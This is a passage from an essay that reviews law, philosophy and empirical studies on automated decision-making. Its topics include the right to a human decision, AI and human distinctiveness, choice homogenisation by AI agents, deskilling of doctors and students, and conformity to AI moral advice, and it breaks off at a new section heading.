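*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces the idea that some decisions should be left to humans to a 1978 French law on computing and civil liberties. The law barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that described a person's profile or personality. A second clause extended the rule to administrative decisions. The wording would apparently have barred a French judge from basing a sentence on a score such as COMPAS, even if she made the final decision herself.

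Later European rules were narrower. A 1995 directive required member states to give people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated them. Huq found that neither law had much practical effect and only one German court decision seemed to have touched on the directive's rule.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gave the right more force, because it binds companies and public bodies directly and carries large fines. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Huq notes that companies might come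 to collect such consent routinely. Parole falls outside the Regulation, because a separate directive covers criminal justice.

The word "solely" causes the most difficulty. According to official guidance that Huq cites, Article 22 does not apply if a person meaningfully reviews the decision and takes other factors into account. But the Regulation doesn't explain how to assess the quality of that review. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also criticises this gap. A European agency that copied Nevada's plan could argue that a referee's five-minute review took its rulings outside Article 22, and the claimants would have to show that the review was a formality.

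Courts and legislators have since both extended and relaxed the limits on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22 for decisions that don't involve sensitive data such as health records. It allows more of these decisions to be solely automated, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

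American law has no general equivalent, but in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court also held that a risk score may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. Huq sees other possible foundations in the Constitution. For example, if the right to a jury stops a judge from replacing jurors, it should also stop a machine from doing so.

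### Better decisions instead of human ones

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. He examines four possible justifications: a human might be more accurate, give people a better chance to take part and offer their reasons, reach a more reasoned and individual judgement, or avoid wider harms to society such as a shift in power. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

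He argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem. People choose what a system predicts and which data it learns from, so the dispute is largely about when humans take part, not whether they do. Insisting that a human make the final decision can also do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. When people made the choices instead, they found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

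Instead, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 in 100 of the prisoners it rates at a 30 per cent risk reoffend. Huq's right would also require due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes him as favouring a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that public preferences may eventually shift towards AI.

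Huq and Susienka disagree less than it may seem. Huq says that machines should not decide where no measurable quantity captures what the decision is about, or where it requires a moral judgement, but he would let them make predictions for bail and sentencing. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether a decision such as parole can be split into a forecast for the machine and a moral judgement for people. Judging by the formula for the parole threshold, it can in theory. In practice, the person can easily end up doing no more than signing off, as the Nevada plan shows.

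A different right, the right to challenge AI decisions, might do more for people whom machines treat wrongly. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes giving individuals a right to contest such decisions, modelled on due process. With that right, Taylor would not have had to depend on a conscientious official.

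*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, September 2026) goes further and concludes that the right in Article 22 has "failed on all counts", including accuracy and the protection of dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by other means, since keeping humans in the loop is not enough on its own. For someone in Taylor's position, that could mean being able to understand and change the outcome. This would not fully satisfy Susienka, because Taylor could win her appeal without anyone having borne the weight of the original refusal.

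## Whether AI threatens what sets humans apart

A woman who wins her appeal against a machine's decision may still feel uneasy that a machine could make such a decision. Only people used to judge other people's circumstances, and it seems to her that each task machines learn leaves less that is special about being human.

### Exclusive, essential and individual traits

People use the word "distinctive" in three ways that are easy to confuse. A trait can be exclusive, meaning that only humans have it, as playing chess was until people programmed computers to play. A trait can be essential, meaning that it is part of being human, as caring for one's children arguably is. Or a trait can be individual, meaning that it sets one person apart from another, like a taste for obscure jazz.

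Humans can lose one of these and keep the others. Chess is no longer exclusive to humans, but that made no one less human, since most people had never played it well. Caring for one's children is essential to human life even though wolves do it too. People can also lose their individuality without any machine gaining a human ability. If every couple in a town copied their wedding vows from the same printed book, the vows would all be alike. But if a machine could write better vows than any human, couples would remain as different from one another as before, as long as they kept writing their own.

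The traits that seem uniquely human also depend on what people compare themselves with. Benoît Monin, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, makes this point in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, an interview with Simmons (2023). When people compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language, reason and logic. Computers turned out to be good at much of this, so these traits are now a poor way to distinguish humans from machines.

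### Turing's consolation and Mazlish's fourth break

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, addresses an objection he called "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. Turing traced this to a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they must be, since they could then never lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He didn't consider the objection substantial enough to refute, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, suggesting that it be sought in the transmigration of souls.

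Turing's joke is fair, since a conclusion can be unwelcome and still true. But people who need consoling have usually lost something, and he didn't examine what that might be.

In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1967), the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people would have to give up the idea of a break between humans and machines. He drew on Freud's claim that science had dealt three blows to human self-love: Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud himself showed that people are not masters of their own minds. Following the psychologist Jerome Bruner, Mazlish described each blow as the end of a supposed break in nature, with only the one between humans and machines remaining. He thought the pride that stopped people from giving it up was also a source of their distrust of technology.

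This history is somewhat reassuring. People went on thinking that their lives mattered after Copernicus and Darwin, so they may get used to thinking machines as well. But unlike those discoveries, machines can also take people's jobs and influence decisions such as who gets parole. Someone could therefore accept Mazlish's whole account of human pride and still object to what a particular machine does.

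### The argument from lost distinctiveness

The argument that AI takes something from humanity has four premises.

1. Some ability, such as reasoning, makes humans what they are.
2. Machines now have that ability.
3. An ability that machines share no longer sets humans apart.
4. Losing what sets humans apart is a real loss.

Therefore AI has already caused humans a real loss.

The argument depends on a change of meaning, because its first premise is that reasoning is essential to humans, while its third shows only that reasoning is no longer exclusive to them. Hearts are essential to people even though pigs have them too, and reasoning could likewise stay central to human life no matter how many machines did it.

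Mathematics is a good test of the second premise because a proof is either valid or not, whoever wrote it. By 2026, AI systems could prove results that mathematicians had not proved and do much of the practical work of a research project. A sceptic can therefore no longer deny the premise by pointing to arithmetic errors, and has to argue that producing a correct proof is not the same as reasoning.

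The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. According to the note, AI researchers define intelligence by what a system produces, regardless of how, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes emotions, a moral sense and a life lived in a body.

The second premise is true of a growing part of mathematics if reasoning means reaching correct conclusions. But if reasoning also requires understanding the proof and caring whether it is right, a correct proof alone can't show that a machine has reasoned. This stricter definition would also exclude some humans, such as a student who gets full marks by following a procedure she doesn't understand. Monin notices the same double standard in people who dismiss AI's achievements as mimicry, even though humans also learn by imitation.

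The third premise also has a gap. Even if humans share each of their abilities with something else, they may be the only ones to have them all. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two aspects of mind as Bigman and Gray, agency (thinking) and experience (feeling). People tend to think that agency separates them from animals and that experience separates them from robots. Even if clever machines were common, it would still be unusual for a being to have both, as humans do when they plan for old age and also dread it.

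The fourth premise matters most to people who feel threatened. If astronomers discovered a distant species that reasons, paints and falls in love, humans would no longer be unique, but a human child in pain would matter exactly as much as before. If so, her worth doesn't come from belonging to a unique species.

Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), helps to explain why. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. A second copy of a rare stamp makes the first one cheaper because scarcity affects price, but scarcity doesn't affect dignity. Kant based dignity on the ability to govern oneself by moral law, but he extended it to every rational being. On his view, a machine that acquired this ability would gain dignity without reducing that of humans.

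This defeats the fourth premise as a claim about worth, but people can lose other things. A translator with thirty years' experience has lost something when anyone can get a good translation for free, even though nobody has disrespected her. She can keep her dignity and still miss being needed. Telling her that her worth is intact would be accurate but wouldn't help much.

### Dignity that does not rest on abilities

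The Vatican's note is unusually explicit in rejecting the fourth premise. It holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills, achievements or success, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have it. The note warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same encourages people to value one another for the work they can do.

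The note therefore rejects both the claim that machines can think and the claim that humans would be worth less if they could. Progress in AI could weaken only the first rejection. The note explicitly describes some of AI's limits, such as its inability to replicate moral discernment, as current. It also relies on AI having no body, which is less clearly true of a robot with sensors. Someone who accepted the note's account of dignity could concede these points without concluding that humans are worth less.

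The Vatican's position is harder to accept for people who don't believe in God. It may also base human worth on ability more than it seems to, since the note calls intelligence an essential aspect of how humans are made in God's image. The Vatican answers that rationality belongs to human nature, however well or badly a person exercises it. A critic could reply that this still bases worth on an ability, though one that belongs to the species instead of the individual.

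Pope Leo XIV took up the theme in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026. He repeats that dignity does not depend on a person's capacities, according to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, and warns against people seeing themselves as "a project to be optimized". OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* quotes him criticizing the pretence that everything about a person can be translated into "data and performance". These warnings are about how people will come to see themselves and one another, whatever their true worth. Psychologists have begun to study those perceptions.

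### Redrawing the line

Much of this research uses social identity theory, which holds that people define their group partly by contrast with other groups. Distinctiveness threat is the unease people feel when another group seems to share the traits that define their own. They can respond by changing their minds about which traits matter.

Monin and Erik Santoro began looking for this response after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. According to Simmons, they listed 20 human traits. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, communicating and remembering, and ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, by a small margin on the shared traits and a large one on the rest.

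About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive traits. Further experiments had the same result, including one in which people were told only that AI was improving. The researchers had also expected readers to give lower ratings to the traits that humans share with AI, such as logic, but those ratings did not fall.

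In three experiments with 920 Chinese adults, Xu and colleagues report a different result. In the first two, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, while others read that robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were still in their infancy. In the third, everyone read about advances in robots. One group then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show human-like agency, and the other read that it was not, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. Participants rated seven abilities related to agency, such as planning and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). In the last two experiments, they also rated abilities related to experience, such as feeling emotions.

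| Experiment | Text that participants read | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | Robots have high agency | 4.65 | – |
| | No text | 5.01 | – |
| | Robots have low agency | 5.20 | – |
| 2 (350 people) | Robots have high agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| | Robots have low agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| 3 (330 people) | Robots' agency is like humans' | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| | Robots' agency is fundamentally different | 4.84 | 6.16 |

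People who read about capable robots rated agency as less important to being human, while their ratings for experience barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect their sense of being different by deciding that agency matters less to being human. In the second experiment, the feeling that robots threaten human distinctiveness rose from 4.09 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale, but by the researchers' figures this accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in agency ratings. When they manipulated the threat directly in the third experiment, agency ratings differed by just 0.2 points.

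Santoro and Monin found that shared traits kept their importance, while Xu and colleagues found that they lost some. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used traits people had long associated with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. That explains part of the apparent disagreement, but Santoro and Monin's shared traits also included communicating, which Xu and colleagues tested too.

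A simpler explanation is that the teams asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT is excellent at planning might well decide that planning is essential to such machines and move her answer towards the robot end of the scale, without thinking planning any less important to people. Xu and colleagues' result may therefore show that people raised their opinion of robots, which would not conflict with Santoro and Monin's result.

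The teams also got different results for the traits that machines seem to lack. These traits became more important in Santoro and Monin's experiments but not in those of Xu and colleagues, probably because the comparison groups differed. Santoro and Monin's control group read about trees, whereas all the participants in Xu's second and third experiments read about robots. Ratings for experience were also above 6 out of 7 in every group, which left little room for an increase.

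Santoro and Monin's participants responded, in effect, by revising the argument's first premise. Such a revision can reflect a real discovery. People once assumed that only a generally intelligent being could play master-level chess. When computers did it without being able to hold a conversation, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor sign of general intelligence. A revision is suspicious only when it is made solely because a machine has passed the old test, since a definition of humanity that changes whenever a machine catches up can never turn out to be wrong.

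### Machines that seem to feel

If people increasingly see feelings as what makes them human, machines that appear to have feelings should unsettle them more than machines that only reason. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill ran five experiments on such machines, with 1,908 participants in total. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*. Kim and McGill expected people to mentally group an emotionally skilled machine with humans. Because the machine would still seem to have less of a mind than a person, they expected this grouping to lower people's idea of what humans are like.

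In the first experiment, 195 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsules and tracking their every movement.

The next two experiments tested when this happens. In the second, with 451 participants, the dancing robot increased dehumanisation (seeing people as more mechanical or more like animals), but only if the robot's abilities were comparable to a human's. When the researchers gave it superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, the dancing robot instead made people seem more human. In the third, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an AI system that made brilliant medical diagnoses, or a simple program for analysing surveys. Only reading about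 the therapist increased dehumanisation.

This fits with Santoro and Monin's findings. People can think of warmth as distinctively human when they compare themselves with a clever but cold machine, but a machine that seems warm takes that contrast away.

The last two experiments measured behaviour. In the first, people who had read about AI with remarkable emotional abilities rated a typical person as less human. They were also more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, even though they had just read about allegedly dehumanising conditions at Amazon. In the second, people who had read about an emotionally skilled customer service assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human agents.

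Both results have other possible explanations. An article praising AI could improve people's opinion of technology companies, including Amazon. Someone who believes the assistant handles upset customers well may assume the human agents have an easier job and need less support. Dolan also gives no effect sizes, so the effects may be small.

If the findings hold up, they matter for the fourth premise in a way that the philosophical reply doesn't address. A call-centre worker's worth does not depend on whether a machine can sound sympathetic, but employers and customers might treat her worse if such machines lead them to think less of people. They would be making a mistake in moral reasoning, and showing that it is a mistake would not necessarily stop them from making it.

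Teenagers who use AI heavily do not seem to think less of people. In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, the teenagers rated humans 8.41 for agency on average and AI 4.63. For experience, the averages were 8.69 and 2.71. The gap was smaller among those who used AI more, but only because they rated AI higher, as their ratings of humans did not differ significantly from those of their peers.

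The survey can't show whether using AI changed the teenagers' views or whether teenagers who already thought more highly of AI used it more. Its measure of use also included things like unlocking a phone with one's face, which doesn't involve interacting with an emotional machine. Older teenagers rated humans lower than younger ones did, but they didn't use AI more, so AI use probably doesn't explain the difference.

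### Comparing oneself with AI

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny found that people who saw creative work attributed to generative AI were more confident in their own ability to do the same kind of thing, and sometimes more willing to try, than people who saw identical work attributed to a human peer. The 11 experiments, with 6,801 participants in total, used jokes, stories, poems and pictures. For creative work, this is almost the opposite of Anders's view that people feel ashamed beside their machines.

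Reich and Teeny explain this as social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability against other people's. Someone who hears a friend tell a good story may feel like a poor storyteller, and hearing a worse storyteller would make her more confident. Most people assume that AI is bad at creative work because it has no imagination or personal experience. They compare themselves with this general impression of AI rather than with the particular joke they are shown, so the effect appeared whether the work was good or bad. It was weaker for factual tasks, where people consider AI at least their equal.

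The extra confidence may be unwarranted, since labelling a poem as AI-written doesn't improve the reader's own ability to write one. It could still help someone who is too intimidated to begin. But it depends on the belief that machines are not very creative. If people stopped believing that, Reich and Teeny's theory predicts that the boost would disappear and might even turn into discouragement. Many people can already compare themselves with AI regularly. In a survey, 150 social media users guessed on average that AI had made 42 per cent of the visual art and 29 per cent of the humour they saw on social media.

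### People who choose alike

AI could also reduce individuality, even if everyone agreed that machines cannot think or feel. The risk arises when many people let similar systems choose for them. A language model tends to produce the words and choices that are most common in its training data. If someone asks it for a romantic film that everyone should see, it is more likely to suggest *The Notebook* than something obscure.

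In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals tested whether AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, would make people's choices more alike. They used data from 1,000 Americans who had shared their Facebook profiles with researchers between 2007 and 2012. For each person, they drew 50 pairs of pages the person already followed, such as those of singers or newspapers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile the model had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

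A chosen page counted as less distinctive the more popular it was. Choosing Eminem, whom 12,353 people in the data followed, was therefore less distinctive than choosing Edith Piaf, whom 69 followed. Both agents tended to choose more popular pages than random selection did, with an effect of d = 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. An effect of 0.21 means that a random set of picks would be more distinctive than the generic agent's about 56 per cent of the time.

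The researchers also measured how varied each person's choices were, using a formula called normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_k log₂ p_k) / log₂ k

Here k is the number of categories, such as music, sport and television, and each p is the share of choices in one category. H is 1 if the choices are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one category. With two categories, an even split gives 1 and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.47. The personalised agent reduced this variety more than the generic one (d = 0.31 against 0.21). An agent that knows a woman loves jazz will keep choosing jazz for her, which keeps her different from other people but makes her more predictable.

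By a second measure, based on the personalities of each page's followers, the personalised agent reduced variety slightly (d = 0.09), while the generic agent increased it (d = 0.12).

These effects are small, and the comparison with random picks may exaggerate them. A woman choosing for herself might pick the singers she loves most, who could well be popular and all in the same genre, so her choices might also be less distinctive and less varied than a random set. Matz and colleagues treat the random picks as a stand-in for human choice because both pages in every pair came from the user's real behaviour, but following a page does not show how much she likes it. On the other hand, their agents could choose only between things the user already liked. An agent with a whole shop or streaming service to choose from could push her much further towards what is popular.

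Writing may be changing in the same way. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* summarises an opinion paper by Zhivar Sourati, Alireza Ziabari and Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California. They argue that people who polish their prose with a chatbot lose some of their personal style, and that chatbots favour the language and values of Western, educated and rich societies. They also think people who never use a chatbot may feel pressure to write like everyone else to seem credible.

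Sourati and colleagues point to studies in which individuals had more ideas with a chatbot's help, but groups had fewer than when their members pooled their own ideas without one. As an invented example, suppose ten colleagues each think of three ideas that nobody else has, which gives the group 30. With a chatbot, each has five, but four of them are the same for everyone. Each colleague has gained two ideas, but the group now has only 14. People might not notice this loss because each of them sees only her own longer list.

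The researchers want developers to build more real-world diversity into their models, and Matz and colleagues suggest a dial that lets users decide how adventurous their agent should be. Either change could make people's choices more varied, but John Stuart Mill would still have objected to letting an agent make them. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except the ape-like one of imitation, and that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice. On that view, a woman whose agent picked exactly the films she would have picked has still lost something, because she didn't choose them herself.

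## Whether people lose abilities they hand over

Mill also wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. If he was right, handing decisions to machines could leave people less able to make decisions themselves, whether or not they feel threatened.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Harry Braverman made the idea well known in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that managers broke skilled trades into simple steps to gain control over workers. The worry now extends to professionals and to abilities beyond technical skill.

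A doctor who examines patients with the help of AI could lose technical skill, such as the ability to see what is on the screen. She could become worse at practical and moral judgement, such as deciding whether an operation is worth the risk for a frail patient. Or she could keep both abilities but stop feeling responsible for a missed tumour. Evidence for one of these losses is not evidence for the others, and researchers have found technical skill easiest to measure.

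### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

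Nineteen endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out these 1,443 examinations. Before they had the AI system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but these are rare and the study was too small to detect a modest fall.

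Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a machine's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Using the system, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before it arrived. An earlier randomised trial had shown that this system raises detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have reached about 34 per cent. The doctors may have become so inattentive that the system could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI even if no doctor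 had lost any skill.

The later patients may well have differed from the earlier ones. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The researchers could not fully adjust for differences between the patients, because they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination for more than a third of those in the main comparison. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

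A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. A stronger study would have introduced AI at some centres and not at others during the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also mentions seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians found only the Polish study.

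Even if AI did cause the fall, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, and "deskilling" may be the wrong word. They had decades of experience and still examined almost half their patients without AI, so they hardly lacked practice. A driver used to a parking sensor may likewise look over her shoulder less in a car without one, though she still knows how. If the doctors' attention slackened in the same way, it might recover quickly once they knew they were working without AI.

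### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), fits that interpretation. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and again without it. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

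| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. The less experienced ones found more polyps while they had AI, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from the first phase once adjusted for differences between patients. The unadjusted results suggested that they had kept some of the gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. The trial therefore found no lasting loss or improvement.

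Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any effect on their attention may have worn off. If so, a hospital that removed the system could expect its doctors to recover. But many hospitals will want to use AI for some patients and not others, so the Polish study is more relevant to them.

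The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, not much less than the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and counting only larger polyps would miss a decline in detecting tiny ones. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after endoscopists started using it. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide some loss.

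Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm deskilling and have no established solution to it yet. So far, one study suggests that AI makes experienced doctors worse at their work, and a larger one did not find a lasting effect.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

People who have not yet learned a skill may be at greater risk than experts. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which a scientific journal published in 2025, tested this in a randomised experiment. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large high school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

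Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped prepare and which gave hints rather than answers. A control group used only traditional resources such as textbooks. All of them then took a test.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the control group but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Those with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly and did about as well as the control group on the test. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and so did worse once they had to work on their own.

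Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish comparison. But these students failed to gain an ability rather than losing one they had. That could be worse, because a student who never learned algebra can't recover the skill just by paying attention again, as an expert who has become careless can. The experiment covered only a few sessions, with a chatbot from 2023, and can't show how students fare after years of using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that FutureEd discusses, supports the same conclusion but has not yet been peer reviewed.

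A teacher relying only on the practice scores would also have misjudged how much students had learned. Both groups with AI scored far higher than their classmates during practice, but neither had learned more. An institution that judges people's skills by the work they produce with a machine could make the same mistake.

### Moral skills and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to morality in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. Besides good intentions, being good takes skills such as noticing that a colleague is in distress or knowing when a blunt truth would only be cruel. On this view, people develop these skills by using them repeatedly in real situations and seeing how their actions affect others. If machines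 take over those situations, fewer people will develop the skills, and so fewer will gain the practical wisdom that good character depends on.

Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for people. A soldier whose weapon selects the targets gets less practice in deciding when not to shoot. A daughter whose robot looks after her father may never learn the patience that caring for him would have taught her. Vallor does not think this outcome is inevitable. Technology could also improve people's moral skills, for example by giving an exhausted carer enough relief to be kind.

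Whether people lose a moral skill they hand over depends largely on whether they can practise it elsewhere. A judge who lets a program choose her sentences still has to be fair to her children and honest with her friends, so she is unlikely to lose her moral sense altogether. But she gets no practice there in weighing a victim's anger against a defendant's remorse. Moral deskilling therefore seems most plausible for skills that belong to a particular role, and members of a parole board could lose those skills while remaining decent people. This has been argued but not shown. To test it, researchers would have to follow people for years and agree on what counts as better moral judgement, which is much harder than counting the polyps a doctor finds.

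Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum make a related argument in MIT Sloan Management Review. They borrow the philosopher John Dewey's idea that judgement brings "an incomplete situation to its fulfilment", and argue that this takes imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, none of which a calculation needs. They fear that people who rely on machines will come to treat the "correct" result of a calculation as the right thing to do, and that this could change human morality, perhaps irreversibly.

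The formula for the parole threshold shows how that could happen. Once somebody has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, the formula gives the threshold. Board members who apply the same threshold every week for ten years may forget that it depends on someone's judgment, and describe a prisoner as "over the limit" as if the limit were a fact about him.

However, the judgement that calculation replaces isn't always good. The experts whom Meehl and Dawes studied used plenty of imagination in their forecasts, but simple sums predicted at least as well. Replacing that part of their work with arithmetic was arguably an improvement. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum's argument is strongest when people use a calculation to settle a question of value without noticing that it is one.

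### AI answers to moral dilemmas

People's moral choices can also change when they hear a machine's opinion before deciding. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this on 165 people in Russia with 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that was unanimously wrong.

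In one group, each participant joined a video call with six other people, who were actors working for the researchers, and always answered after most of the actors had given the same answer. A second group heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, and a third heard the AI's answers with a reason of one or two sentences, such as that the choice would minimise harm. For both groups, a researcher was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI chose an option that most people would consider wrong. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

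Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by how far participants' answers were from a set of reference answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but participants in both of those conditions conformed significantly more than those who heard only the AI's answers, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

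This measure may not capture conformity. Venerina and colleagues write that they derived the reference answers from the control group, but answers close to those of uninfluenced people would normally be a sign of independence. The scores show conformity only if the reference answers were instead the ones the actors and the AI gave. The analysis also compares the three influenced groups only with one another, so it can't show how many choices the AI changed.

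In the human group, 56 per cent of the answers that participants spoke aloud differed from those they wrote privately on a form. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6 per cent did. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people merely went along with the group but were persuaded by the AI, and that the AI's influence might therefore last longer. This doesn't quite follow, because the share was even lower, at 0.8 per cent, for the AI that gave no reasons and had less influence. People may have felt no need to hide their opinions from a machine. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

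The experiment therefore provides evidence that the AI influenced people, but not that it eroded their moral skills. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument has not necessarily lost anything, because being moved by reasons is part of good judgement. It is more worrying that such short justifications made so much difference when they supported answers that most people reject. One participant said that the AI had cleared things up for him, but that he had made the decision entirely on his own. People can't easily decide how much weight to give an influence they don't notice, and Venerina and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

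### Cheating through a machine

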